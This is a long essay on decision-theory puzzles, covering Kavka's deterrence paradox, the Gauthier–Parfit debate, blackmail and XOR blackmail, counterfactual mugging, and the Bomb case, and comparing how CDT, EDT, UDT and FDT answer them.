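Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation and defines it by four conditions. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people. That intention would very likely prevent the offence. The harm he threatens is very large but not much greater than the harm he would prevent. If the offence occurred anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

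Kavka argues that in such a situation it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This conflicts with the common belief that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. A man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult is about as bad as a murderer, even if the neighbour keeps quiet. Kavka answers that we usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, because the act is usually its only important effect. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, the act never takes place.

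A rational and morally good defender can't form the intention to retaliate, even when forming it is the right action, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. He could force himself to pledge retaliation, but the resulting disposition would conflict with his own view of the reasons for retaliating. A vengeful person can form the intention without this conflict.

Kavka concludes that a good person may have a duty to try to corrupt himself. Strategists recommend giving control of retaliation to a machine or to someone known to be vengeful. Kavka points out that the defender could also turn himself into someone who would retaliate, for example by entering a re-education programme that he expects to change his values. Kavka imagines one person who refuses to try this, one who succeeds, and one who sincerely tries but turns out to be too good to be corrupted. We tend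 to admire the third most, although he is the only one who fails at what he set out to do.

One objection is that the defender should bluff instead. Kavka agrees that bluffing is usually promising and that few real cases meet his conditions, though nuclear deterrence may be one. He adds that a defender can bluff while trying to acquire the real intention, and that if the disaster is bad enough, even a small chance of success justifies the attempt. In the numerical example, a soft defender who looked exactly like a firm one would lose 5 on average, while a firm one would lose 6. If bluffing raised the chance of an attack from 5% to more than 6%, the defender would lose less on average by being firm.

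### Gauthier's defence of carrying out the threat

Gauthier agrees that it can be rational to form the intention to retaliate, and argues that it is then rational to retaliate. MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) describes this as a challenge to the central dogma of instrumental rationality, that maximising one's own expected utility is always rational. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour think that Gauthier's calculations make sense only if a precommitment ensures that the retaliator will carry out his threat. That would remove the choice Gauthier is trying to justify.

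The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), sides with Kavka. Gauthier had argued that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis replies that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so he can approve of the first and condemn the second. He concedes some ground to Gauthier, because a defender who forms a real intention to retaliate would have to give himself a desire to retaliate, and retaliating would then satisfy one of his desires. But Lewis thinks that satisfying this desire is rational only in a minimal sense if it clashes with everything else the defender wants.

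Lewis likewise sees no need for a single verdict on the people who would launch the missiles. If they had to intend to launch in order to protect their country, they are its benefactors, but they are also ready to commit a massacre. He thinks the paradox has nothing to do with the deterrence that the United States actually practised.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, attacks Gauthier with a story about a misprediction. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. This should deter the bomber, but in a momentary lapse he threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for the other man to refuse and die.

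Gauthier accepted this at first, but later held that an agent need not stick to a disposition once he has reason to think acquiring it made his life worse. Parfit then changes the story. The disposition has already saved the man's life, so acquiring it was good for him on balance, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut, but he should still refuse on Gauthier's revised view. Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is in the agent's interests. But he also wanted to show that keeping promises is rational, and someone who has already received the benefit of a promise might gain by losing his trustworthiness just long enough to break it.

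Parfit allows that it may be rational to become a threat-ignorer. He points out that acquiring useful dispositions is also rational under the ordinary theory of self-interest, and he disagrees with Gauthier only about whether it is rational to act on them. He gives the example of a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane so that a robber can't gain anything by threatening him. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This achieves nothing, since the robber saw him take the drug and needs no further proof, but it is rational on Gauthier's view.

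To common sense, this seems to refute Gauthier, but a defender of UDT can answer part of it. The best available policy would be to take the drug and burn as little as possible, which excludes useless burning. The man's madness may prevent him from following a better policy, but that doesn't make the burning part of a good one. The coconut case is harder to answer, because the bomber is supposed to foresee the refusal itself.

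In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) works mainly from an example about two farmers. One will harvest his crops next week and the other in two weeks. Both would gain by working together, but the first farmer is about to retire to Florida and will have no selfish reason to return the help. His neighbour can tell whether an assurance is sincere, and the first farmer can't sincerely promise to do something that he believes he will have sufficient reason not to do. Gauthier proposes that the first farmer should choose among whole courses of action, and return the help because doing so is part of the best course he could have chosen.

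By this time Gauthier's theory covered assurances but no longer covered threats. Someone who keeps an assurance still gains from the arrangement. A farmer who returns the help is better off than if he had harvested alone, and a hitchhiker who pays is better off than if the driver had left him to die. Someone who carries out a threat has already failed to deter the attack, and retaliating adds to the loss. A defender who retaliates loses 120, while a soft defender in the same attack loses 100. The ex ante calculation gives this difference no special weight, since it counts only how often each outcome occurs and how large the loss is.

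### Paying a blackmailer

A person can discourage blackmail by being someone who would refuse to pay. Suppose exposing his secret would cost him 100, and a blackmailer could demand 20 to keep quiet. She makes the threat only if she expects him to pay, and she carries it out if he refuses. If her predictions are right 95% of the time, a payer loses 19 on average and a refuser loses 5.

Once threatened, followers of CDT and EDT would pay 20 rather than lose 100. Followers of UDT would refuse, as would followers of FDT if the blackmailer models their reasoning. But if the blackmailer's predictions are 95% accurate, refusing is the better policy only when she asks for more than about 5.3. If she asks for 1, a payer loses 0.95 on average and a refuser loses 5, so even followers of UDT would pay.

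In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to functional decision theory (FDT) with a case of blackmail. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain that he will never be in a similar position again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. FDT tells him to refuse because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz replies that this is irrelevant because the victim has already received one and can't change that.

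A reader replied in the comments that FDT would recommend paying if the demand were small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. Schwarz agreed, but said his objection needs only one possible case where the blackmailer is fallible and FDT still advises refusing. He is right, although such a case has to be extreme. If ruin would cost the victim $100,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in 100,000. The refuser Schwarz describes is therefore extraordinarily unlucky, and the dispute is over whether his bad luck should affect what he does now.

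Another reader argued that the situations where FDT does worse are less probable than those where it does better. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average. He thinks a better test would compare how people do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. On that test, a refuser who has been threatened does worse than a payer who has been threatened, and it doesn't matter that few refusers are ever threatened. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is the right one, and FDT's supporters can't prove theirs from neutral premises either.

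Some defenders of FDT say that a person who seems to be facing blackmail may only be the hypothetical person in the blackmailer's forecast. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real. That is a fair answer if the blackmailer forecasts from character or past behaviour. If she simulates him in detail, he can't be so sure, and even CDT may then favour refusing, just as it can favour one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

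Schwarz also doubts that anyone needs a new decision theory to resist blackmail. A proud man who would rather ruin himself and the blackmailer than submit has a reason to refuse under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. The reader who had raised the size of the demand objected that this confuses a person's goals with his strategy for achieving them. Pride also doesn't reduce the damage when the blackmailer's forecast is wrong. Like the firm defender, a proud man whom she expects to pay harms himself by proving her wrong. He still loses his reputation, though he may think the defiance was worth it.

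### XOR blackmail

In ordinary blackmail, the blackmailer causes the harm if the victim refuses. Soares and Fallenstein devised a case in which the blackmailer has no influence on the harm. In it, an artificial agent that trades shares estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a simpler story about a homeowner who has heard a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000 in damage.

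A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour of termites is true. She also forecasts, without error, whether he would pay her $1,000 if she wrote to him. She sends her letter in only two cases, when the house has no termites and he will pay, and when it has termites and he will not. The letter explains this rule. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both.

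| | He would pay on receiving the letter | He would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter; he loses $1,000,000 | Letter; he refuses and loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Letter; he pays $1,000 | No letter; he loses nothing |

Suppose the chance of termites is 0.4%, the same as the chance of scandal in the original version. A payer loses $4,996 on average, including $996 paid to the predictor, while a refuser loses $4,000. Among 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, we would expect four infested houses in each group, with 996 payers and four refusers receiving letters. Every refuser who gets a letter has termites and no payer who gets one does, but only because the predictor chose whom to write to. Paying changes who gets a letter but doesn't change the number of infested houses.

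A follower of EDT who receives the letter pays, because he can then be certain that he has no termites and he loses only $1,000, whereas if he refused he could be certain that he has them. Before the letter arrives, he would spend up to $996 to bind himself to refuse, because at that point his disposition to refuse is no evidence of termites.

Defenders of EDT reply to similar puzzles by arguing that an agent who already knows his inclinations learns nothing more by acting on them, or that he should choose only an act he would still endorse after learning he had chosen it. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that neither reply helps here, because the correlation between refusing and the harm is perfect. A homeowner who knows he will pay still believes refusing would mean termites, and he still endorses paying. Yudkowsky and Soares say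 he can escape only if he gives paying a probability of zero, so that he can't even consider it.

Followers of CDT refuse because whether the house has termites was settled before the letter came. Followers of FDT also refuse, because a different output of their decision procedure would change whether the predictor wrote, but not whether the house had termites. As with transparent boxes, the two groups disagree about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Followers of CDT say that if a refuser with termites had paid, he would have lost another $1,000 and proved the infallible predictor wrong. Followers of FDT say that the predictor would never have written to him.

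The problem remains even if the predictor makes mistakes. At 95% accuracy, a homeowner who gets the letter and refuses to pay has about a 7% chance of termites, compared with 0.02% if he pays. A follower of EDT would pay as long as the predictor's accuracy was above about 53%. But a refuser loses $4,000 on average however accurate the predictor is. If she mistakes him for a payer, he gets a letter he throws away when his house is sound, or no letter but the same repair bill when he has termites.

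## Counterfactual mugging with an unequal coin

The homeowner in XOR blackmail gains nothing from a policy of paying, because his policy affects only which letters he gets. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying is worth a lot of money, but an agent who has to pay receives none of it.

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines Omega, an honest predictor who can work out what a man would do in situations he doesn't face. Omega tells him that she tossed a fair coin and it came up tails, and she asks him for $100. If it had come up heads, she would have given him $10,000, but only if she had predicted that he would pay the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing was worth nothing. Now that the coin has landed tails, paying costs him $100 and brings him nothing.

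Nesov rules out some easy reasons to pay. The man will never meet Omega again. He first heard of the game after the toss, so he couldn't have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 if he refused. He also can't justify paying as a way to get $10,000 for another version of himself. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a coin might land heads in some branches of reality and tails in others, but Nesov stipulates that this one lands tails in almost all of them.

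According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, followers of UDT pay and followers of CDT and EDT refuse. Paying can't cause the coin to have landed heads, and since the man already knows it landed tails, paying isn't evidence of heads either. The wiki calls timeless decision theory's answer undefined. A follower of that theory who updates on what he sees has no reason to pay, because chance put him in this position and a different choice would not have changed the toss. Followers of FDT pay if Omega models their reasoning, at least in the version of FDT that ignores what the agent has observed.

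### Changing the odds

Suppose the coin lands tails with probability p. If Omega never errs, a payer expects (1 − p) × $10,000 − p × $100, which is positive when p is below 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. If she is right with probability R about payers and refusers alike, refusers sometimes get the $10,000 by mistake, and paying is the better policy when

(2R − 1)(1 − p) × $10,000 > p × $100.

This is again the condition sB > pk, but B now shrinks as the request becomes more likely, because Omega gives out money only on heads.

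| Chance of the request, p | Average gain from paying, perfect predictor | Accuracy above which paying is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | −$89.90 | None is high enough |
| 0.99 | $1 | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | $910 | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | $4,950 | 50.5% |
| 0.01 | $9,899 | 50.005% |
| 0.000001 | $9,999.99 | 50.0000005% |

When the request is nearly certain, followers of UDT refuse to pay, like everyone else. At p = 0.99 they pay only if Omega almost never errs, and even with a perfect predictor they gain just a dollar on average.

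At the other extreme, Omega asks for the money in only one game in a million. In the other 999,999, she gives the man $10,000 or nothing, depending on what she thinks he would have done if she had asked. If he would pay, he is almost certain to get the $10,000, even though he will almost certainly never be asked. His willingness to pay costs him an average of a hundredth of a cent per game.

As in the flood, a payer loses far more from the predictor's errors than from the payments. If Omega is 95% accurate, he loses about $500 on average, five million times what he expects to pay, because she sometimes mistakes him for a refuser.

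He is unlikely ever to expose such an error, because if the coin lands heads and Omega wrongly gives him nothing, he can't show that he would have paid on tails. But Omega's accuracy is easier to measure than that of the predictor who fills transparent boxes, because the coin determines who is asked to pay. In the hitchhiker's case, the driver's misjudgment itself keeps an honest hitchhiker from reaching the city. If Omega writes down a forecast for everyone before tossing, the people who get tails are a random sample, and she can use their choices to measure how often she is wrong about both payers and refusers. On average, she can check half of her forecasts this way with a fair coin, but only one in a million with the million-to-one coin. If she makes forecasts only after the coin lands heads, she can never check any of them.

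Rarity also makes the story harder to believe. Someone who hears that a million-to-one event has happened, and that he therefore owes a stranger $100, should suspect a con artist. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* thought that with high enough stakes, a person should sooner conclude that he had gone insane than that he had met Omega. Nesov avoids this problem by stipulating that Omega is honest.

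Without that stipulation, a follower of UDT may hand over $100 while almost certain that he is being cheated. Suppose he is equally likely to meet an honest Omega with the million-to-one coin or a con artist who always claims that it landed tails. About a million requests then come from con artists for every one from Omega. If he can't tell them apart, paying is still the better policy ex ante, because it costs him $100 if he meets the con artist and earns him an average of almost $10,000 if he meets Omega. It remains better until con artists are about a hundred times as common as honest predictors.

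### Whether to pay

One of Nesov's readers defends paying by asking the man to imagine that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells him that she would have given him $10,000 if he were the kind of person who pays on tails. He would then wish he were that kind of person. The reader concludes that if the man wants to be someone who pays, he has to pay when asked. Another reader replies that this treats heads and tails as equally likely when the coin has already landed.

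The first reader appeals to dynamic consistency, the requirement that an agent carry out the plan he would have made. Before the toss, a man would have spent up to $4,950 to commit himself to paying, or almost $10,000 if the coin was the million-to-one kind. But Nesov's man never made a plan, so he has to follow the one he would have made if he had heard of the game earlier, which is a stronger requirement than keeping his word.

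A reader tries to make paying seem natural with a lottery story. A man is out when a salesman calls with his last two $100 tickets, one of which will win $10,000. The man's friend Bob buys one for him, and it loses. Most people would pay Bob back. But as other readers point out, the man wants to keep Bob's friendship and encourage him to do such favours again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected the man not to repay him for a losing ticket. Without that condition, the story lacks the forecast that makes Nesov's case difficult.

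A symmetrical version of the game gives a better argument. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the man $10,000 if he would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, and someone who never pays gets nothing. A man who refuses to consider what he would have done in the other case therefore misses out on $9,900 however the coin lands.

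This argument is weaker than it looks when the coin is unequal. Always paying beats never paying at any odds, but if the probability of tails is one in a million, the best policy is to pay only on tails. Someone who follows it gets $10,000 on heads without paying anything, and loses $100 on tails. So the best policy again requires him to give up $100 for nothing in the rare event. The guaranteed profit of $9,900 comes from always paying, so it gives him no reason to follow the best policy.

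The case against paying rests on a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which holds that if an agent knows for certain what each option will bring him, he should choose the one that brings the most. The man knows that he will have $100 more if he refuses. He also knows that the events that could have brought him $10,000 didn't happen, and it doesn't matter how probable they once were.

This objection is more serious than Nesov's small request makes it seem. With the million-to-one coin and a perfect predictor, paying is the best policy, judged before the toss, as long as Omega asks for less than about $10 billion. A follower of UDT who cared only about expected money would hand over a fortune of $9 billion for $10,000 that he knew he would never get. He could rightly say that people like him almost never face this request, but he would still have faced it and lost his fortune.

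As in the dispute over Gauthier's view of deterrence, both sides can accept that the disposition is useful and still disagree about whether acting on it is rational. Some of this disagreement may be about words, but someone who accepts that the disposition is useful still has to decide whether to hand over the $100.

### Choosing an earlier standpoint

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the 0.5 in Nesov's calculation comes from. For someone who hears about the game before the toss, each side has a probability of 0.5. For the man Omega asks for money, tails has a probability of 1. To get $4,950, he has to set aside what he knows about the toss but keep what he knows about Omega and her rules. In Nesov's story, he learns all of this at the same time.

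One of Nesov's readers shows why the choice of standpoint matters by adding a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose a magic box releases No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise. Before the box opens, it is better to be someone who pays Omega if q is below about one third with a fair coin, or about one half with the million-to-one coin. Suppose q is higher than that, but Omega comes out and asks for $100. The man pays if he judges from just before the toss, because he knows by then that he is dealing with Omega, but he refuses if he judges from before the box opened, because No-mega would have rewarded him for refusing.

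Judging from an earlier point doesn't always change the answer. Suppose Omega picks one of two coins at random and tells the man which one she picked. Coin A lands tails once in a thousand tosses, and coin B lands heads once in a thousand. If the prize depends on what he would do with the coin she picked, he should pay if it is A and refuse if it is B, whether he judges from before or after her pick.

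Now suppose that whichever coin she picks, she gives him $10,000 on heads only if he would pay on tails with coin B. Before she picks, being willing to pay with B has an expected cost of $49.95 and an expected gain of $5,000. After he learns that she has picked B, the expected cost is $99.90 and the expected gain is $10. He should therefore be willing to pay if he judges from the earlier standpoint, but not if he judges from the later one. The answers differ because his behaviour with coin B also affects what he would have received with coin A. Judging from an earlier standpoint can change the answer only if what he does now affects what happens in the possibilities he has since ruled out.

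Once an agent sets aside some of his knowledge, it is hard to say where he should stop. He could go back to his childhood, but few adults would want to follow a policy they would have chosen as children, perhaps while believing in a religion they have since rejected. He could instead imagine a much wiser child who knows everything he has learned since, except how the coin landed. Then he needs a rule for what this child knows, and the rule can't just leave out whichever facts would stop him from paying. If he goes back to before he knew anything about the world, he may have no idea which policy is best, because he has to consider every predictor who might have existed.

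In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto (2024) accepts that updateless choice is exactly right for someone who only wants to maximise expected value according to a prior, meaning an initial set of probabilities. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in a complicated world, because poor priors could trap them and they would find it harder to coordinate. For example, two agents with different priors might each commit to a hard bargain, expecting the other to give way. A prior can include the possibility that it is mistaken, but it can't include everything, and an agent who commits to a policy early may do so before he knows what he needs to know.

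One reply is that being trapped by a prior is a fault in how someone forms beliefs, not in how he chooses. But an updateless agent chooses his whole policy using the original probabilities, so if he badly misjudged how common No-mega was, later evidence won't lead him to choose again. Soto's objection seems right for an agent with a poor prior, but it has less force against paying Omega when everyone agrees about her rules and the odds of the coin.

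### When the coin is a fact of mathematics

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin toss with a fact about pi. If the 10,000th digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives $10,000 to people who would have paid had it been even. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit may reasonably give each possibility a probability of 0.5. In an unequal version, Omega could ask for the money only if six particular digits, far beyond any that the man knows, are all zero, which for him has a probability of about one in a million.

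If the digit is even, it couldn't have been odd, so the man who pays gives up money for the sake of something impossible, whereas with an ordinary coin the other outcome could have happened. The ex ante calculation is the same in both cases, because it depends only on what he didn't know.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers whether an updateless agent should also set aside mathematical knowledge. Its example is an AI that can bet on the digits of pi. To act consistently over time, the AI seems to need a fixed "logical prior". It would then keep paying Omega even after the digit had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

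A reader of that post objects that the problem isn't well defined if the agent checks the digit. Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if it had been even and he had confirmed this. There may be no answer, because a correct calculation could never have confirmed it. If the agent doesn't check, Omega can find out what he would do by telling him that the digit is even. Omega could avoid the difficulty by predicting how the agent would respond to being told this, whether or not it is true. But an agent who can calculate the digit instantly would notice if the statement was false, so his response would reveal little about what he would do if it were true.

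*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), written after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that the answer depends on the agent's abilities. An agent who can't work out the digit should agree to pay, but a smarter one who can should not. This fits the thought that nobody should pay for the sake of a case in which 2 + 2 makes 5. A harder case is an agent who couldn't calculate the digit when Omega set up the game but can by the time she asks for the money. Whether he pays depends, again, on which standpoint he judges from.

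### Simulations and self-locating belief

If Omega forecasts by simulation, a man who follows CDT may pay for the same reason as the tenant whose patron simulates him in a flood. Suppose that whenever the coin lands heads, she runs a copy of the man, tells it that the coin landed tails, and asks it for $100. In a million games with the million-to-one coin, she asks about 999,999 copies and one real man.

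In general, someone who hears the request and can't tell whether he is real or a copy should think he is a copy with probability 1 − p and real with probability p. So a follower of CDT who wants the real man to be rich compares (1 − p) × $10,000 with p × $100, just as a follower of UDT does before the toss. CDT and UDT also give the same answer for some imperfect predictors, such as an Omega who runs a copy 90% of the time and otherwise guesses at random, which makes her 95% accurate.

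This agreement depends on a change to the problem. Nesov stipulated that the coin really landed tails and that the man knows it. In the simulation version he no longer knows it, because a copy would be told that the coin landed tails when it hadn't. Someone who pays because he might be a copy is betting that he is one, and he need not accept that anyone should give up $100 while certain of getting nothing for it.

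To see how far this approach can be extended, Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor by a function from the agent's policy, which may include choosing at random, to the probabilities of the predictor's actions. For some functions, they can construct an exact model in which the predictor runs a fixed number of copies of the agent and responds to their choices. Piccione and Rubinstein's result then applies, so a follower of CDT who uses thirding could adopt the policy that is best ex ante.

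They extend the result to any differentiable function, meaning one smooth enough that a small change in the agent's policy has a roughly proportional effect on the predictor's behaviour. Under their rule for assigning credence, Generalised Generalised Thirding, the more strongly the forecast responds to the agent, the more confident he is that he is part of it. The result also covers agents who can make several different observations, as the man can in Nesov's game. Such an agent applies the rule to each observation separately, holding his behaviour after the others fixed.

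The theorem shows that a follower of CDT can adopt the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that he will. He can adopt any policy that he has no reason to depart from once he expects to follow it, and some bad policies meet this condition. Suppose Omega runs two separate copies on heads and gives the real man $10,000 only if both pay. If the man is certain that the other copy would refuse, he thinks that paying can't earn the $10,000 and might cost $100. He therefore refuses, and so does the other copy. With the million-to-one coin, this loses the real man almost $10,000 on average. The bad policy is fragile, because he would pay if he thought the other copy had more than about a five-in-a-billion chance of paying.

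In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, twins in a version of the prisoner's dilemma must each decide whether to testify against the other. The best policy ex ante is to cooperate with probability 0.88. A follower of CDT could adopt it, but she could also always defect, or cooperate with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy of all.

The approach can also fail completely if the predictor's behaviour changes abruptly, for example because she treats even the smallest chance of refusal as a refusal. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with such an abrupt change, no reasonable way of assigning credence lets a follower of CDT adopt the best policy. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of himself that might exist, believes that his choice affects what that copy does, and gives no credence to being in a situation that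 can't arise. Their proof also requires that copies who choose at random do so independently of one another.

Even when the mathematics works, the argument depends on what the copies want. Suppose a copy cares only about its own future, and Omega will switch it off as soon as it answers. The man, who is equally selfish, then has no causal reason to pay. If he is a copy, he gains nothing when the real man gets $10,000, and if he is real, he loses $100. A follower of UDT who judges from before the toss would still pay, because the real man can expect to gain from that policy.

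The argument also requires that he can't tell whether he is a copy. If copies saw a "simulation" label, they could pay while the real man refused, and Omega's forecast would be useless. A difference that doesn't affect his choice can also undermine the argument. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who reason alike but wear shoes of different colours. If each twin looks at her shoes and concludes that she can't be the other, CDT may no longer lead her to the best policy, although their choices are as closely linked as before.

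Many predictors don't simulate anyone. Omega might rely on the man's genes, or on how similar people have behaved. Cooper and colleagues suggest that anything that behaves exactly as he does may count as a copy of him, so he might still identify with her forecast. But the forecast could be just the words "would pay" in a file, and it is hard to believe that those words are a copy of him. Their theorem shows which beliefs would lead a follower of CDT to the best policy, but that is not evidence that the beliefs are true. If he is confident that Omega has run no copies of him, he has no reason to think that simulations make the one-in-a-million request more common, and under CDT he keeps his $100.

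## The Bomb case

The man who pays Omega $100 knows he can't get the prize. In the Bomb case, which the philosopher William MacAskill describes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), a follower of FDT gives up his life to save $100.

An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a bomb, and if he takes it he will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of him to predict his choice. She put a bomb in Left if she expected him to take Right, and put nothing there if she expected him to take Left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). She left a note explaining that she expected him to take Right. He is the last person in the universe, he has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict his behaviour again.

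Followers of CDT and EDT take Right and pay the $100. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's decision procedure had produced "Left", the simulation would have produced it too, and the Left box would have been empty.

MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes this ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing one. A "left-taker" is someone who would take Left even with a bomb in it, and a "right-taker" is someone who would pay to take Right instead. Both take Left if it is empty.

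A left-taker resembles the firm defender in deterrence, who has to harm himself only after the attacker has misjudged him. If he finds a bomb in Left, he can prove the predictor wrong by taking Left anyway, but doing so kills him and nobody is left to learn of the error.

### Before and after he sees the bomb

Let V be the value in dollars that the agent puts on his life, and e the predictor's error rate for both kinds of agent. A right-taker finds a bomb with probability 1 − e and pays $100. A left-taker finds one with probability e and dies. Ex ante, it is better to be a left-taker if

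(1 − e) × $100 > eV.

When e is 10⁻²⁴, this holds unless V is above about $10²⁶, which is nearly a trillion years of the world's present economic output. The case would work with a much less accurate predictor. The table gives expected losses for someone who values his life at $10 million.

| Predictor's error rate | Left-taker's expected loss | Right-taker's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $99.90 |
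| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100.00 |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 | $100.00 |
| 1 in 1 billion | $0.01 | $100.00 |
| 1 in 10²⁴ | $10⁻¹⁷ | $100.00 |

Ex post, he is choosing between certain death and a $100 fee, and the error rate no longer matters.

Taking Left unless there is a bomb in it is the right-taker's policy, so it isn't a compromise. Because the predictor anticipates this policy, someone who follows it pays $100 almost every time.

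Even followers of UDT would take Right if they considered burning to death infinitely bad, but a person with those values could never cross a road to collect $100. One reader of MacAskill's post suspects that the horror of the bomb distorts people's judgment, since most would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one-in-10²⁴ chance of burning them to death. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, left-takers lose $10 on average and right-takers lose $99. In the rare case where a left-taker sees that Left carries the fine, he pays $1,000 when he could have paid $100. This is much less horrifying than burning to death, but it still looks like a mistake to anyone who thinks he should take the cheaper box.

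### The case for paying

MacAskill objects that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that also implies people should refuse Omega. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy it, because an agent who knows exactly what each act will bring doesn't need to calculate expectations. He says a similar principle could cover near-certainty, in response to the objection that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world.

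The usual reasons for accepting a loss are also absent. The agent has no reputation to protect, he will never face another predictor, and nobody else gains from his death. A critic in the comments on a defence of FDT points out that he hasn't received anything either. Parfit's hitchhiker, by contrast, pays $1,000 after a driver has saved his life. MacAskill thinks taking Left is much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT and EDT.

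In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog responds to defenders of FDT who had told him it was unfair to describe the man as burning himself for no benefit, since the man benefits from being a left-taker. He replies that the description is accurate because the man knows, when he chooses, that taking Left will bring him no benefit. He adds that it doesn't matter that few people are ever in the man's position.

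### Does rarity excuse the act?

Heighn (2021), in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, agrees that FDT recommends Left and thinks this is correct. An agent who takes Left almost never sees a bomb there, and when there is no bomb, he lives and keeps his $100. Heighn quotes Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. Demski similarly compares it to a gambler taking an excellent bet, losing, and complaining that the bet no longer looks rational.

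The passenger and the gambler made their choices before they knew the result, and had nothing left to decide afterwards. The man with the bomb knows the result and can still pay $100 to save his life. He is more like a passenger who notices a parachute under his seat as the plane goes down. Boarding may have been sensible, but that gives him no reason not to use the parachute.

A defender can answer that the predictor charges $100 to nearly everyone who would take Right to escape the bomb. That is a better argument, but it depends on the link between the man's disposition and her forecast, and very little on rarity. Suppose a bomb turned up in Left once in 10²⁴ cases, whatever anyone was disposed to do. Left-takers would burn to death just as rarely, but FDT and UDT would recommend paying, because the man would gain nothing by being a left-taker.

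The same defence can also apply when the act is common. Bentham's Bulldog imagines that everyone in the world has fallen into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only the people she predicts will cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. If waking is worth much more than a leg, then under FDT those who wake should cut off the leg, and nearly all of them will.

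So the rarity of the situation doesn't affect whether taking Left is rational. Rarity makes the expected loss from being a left-taker tiny, because the harm of dying is multiplied by 10⁻²⁴ in advance, but the man still loses his life when he takes the box.

Demski also argues more generally that anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by their average results under that process. MacAskill's story gives the predictor's error rate, so it implies a great many cases in which Left is empty. If the story mentioned only a bomb and a fee, CDT and EDT would treat it as the same problem, but FDT would not.

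MacAskill doubts that an agent should be judged by its initial probabilities. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and preferred hummus. MacAskill says that by his original probabilities he should still choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replies that the best policy by those probabilities is to eat whichever sandwich he turns out to prefer. This seems right. As with Omega's two coins, judging from an earlier standpoint changes the answer only if the agent's choice affects the cases he has since ruled out. The sandwiches on offer don't depend on what he would eat if he preferred hummus, but the predictor decides whether to put a bomb in Left based on what the agent would do on seeing one.

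### The best disposition and the best act

MacAskill distinguishes the standard for judging an act from the procedure an agent should follow. A chess player wins by checkmate, but he will play better if he follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing his queen out too early, than if he thinks only about checkmate. MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing mostly that FDT is a good procedure. CDT and EDT are standards for acts, so he finds it odd to treat the three as rivals.

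MacAskill's alternative is "global" CDT, which applies the causal standard to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. Under this theory, it can be rational to become a person who refuses blackmail, and also rational to pay once one has received a threat. MacAskill doesn't call this rational irrationality, because the disposition and the act are separate and each gets a single verdict.

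In the Bomb case, this seems to mean that the agent should be a left-taker but should take Right. He can't do both once the bomb is in front of him, because being a left-taker means taking Left in that situation. If he finds that he can take Right after all, he was a right-taker, and the predictor judged him correctly.

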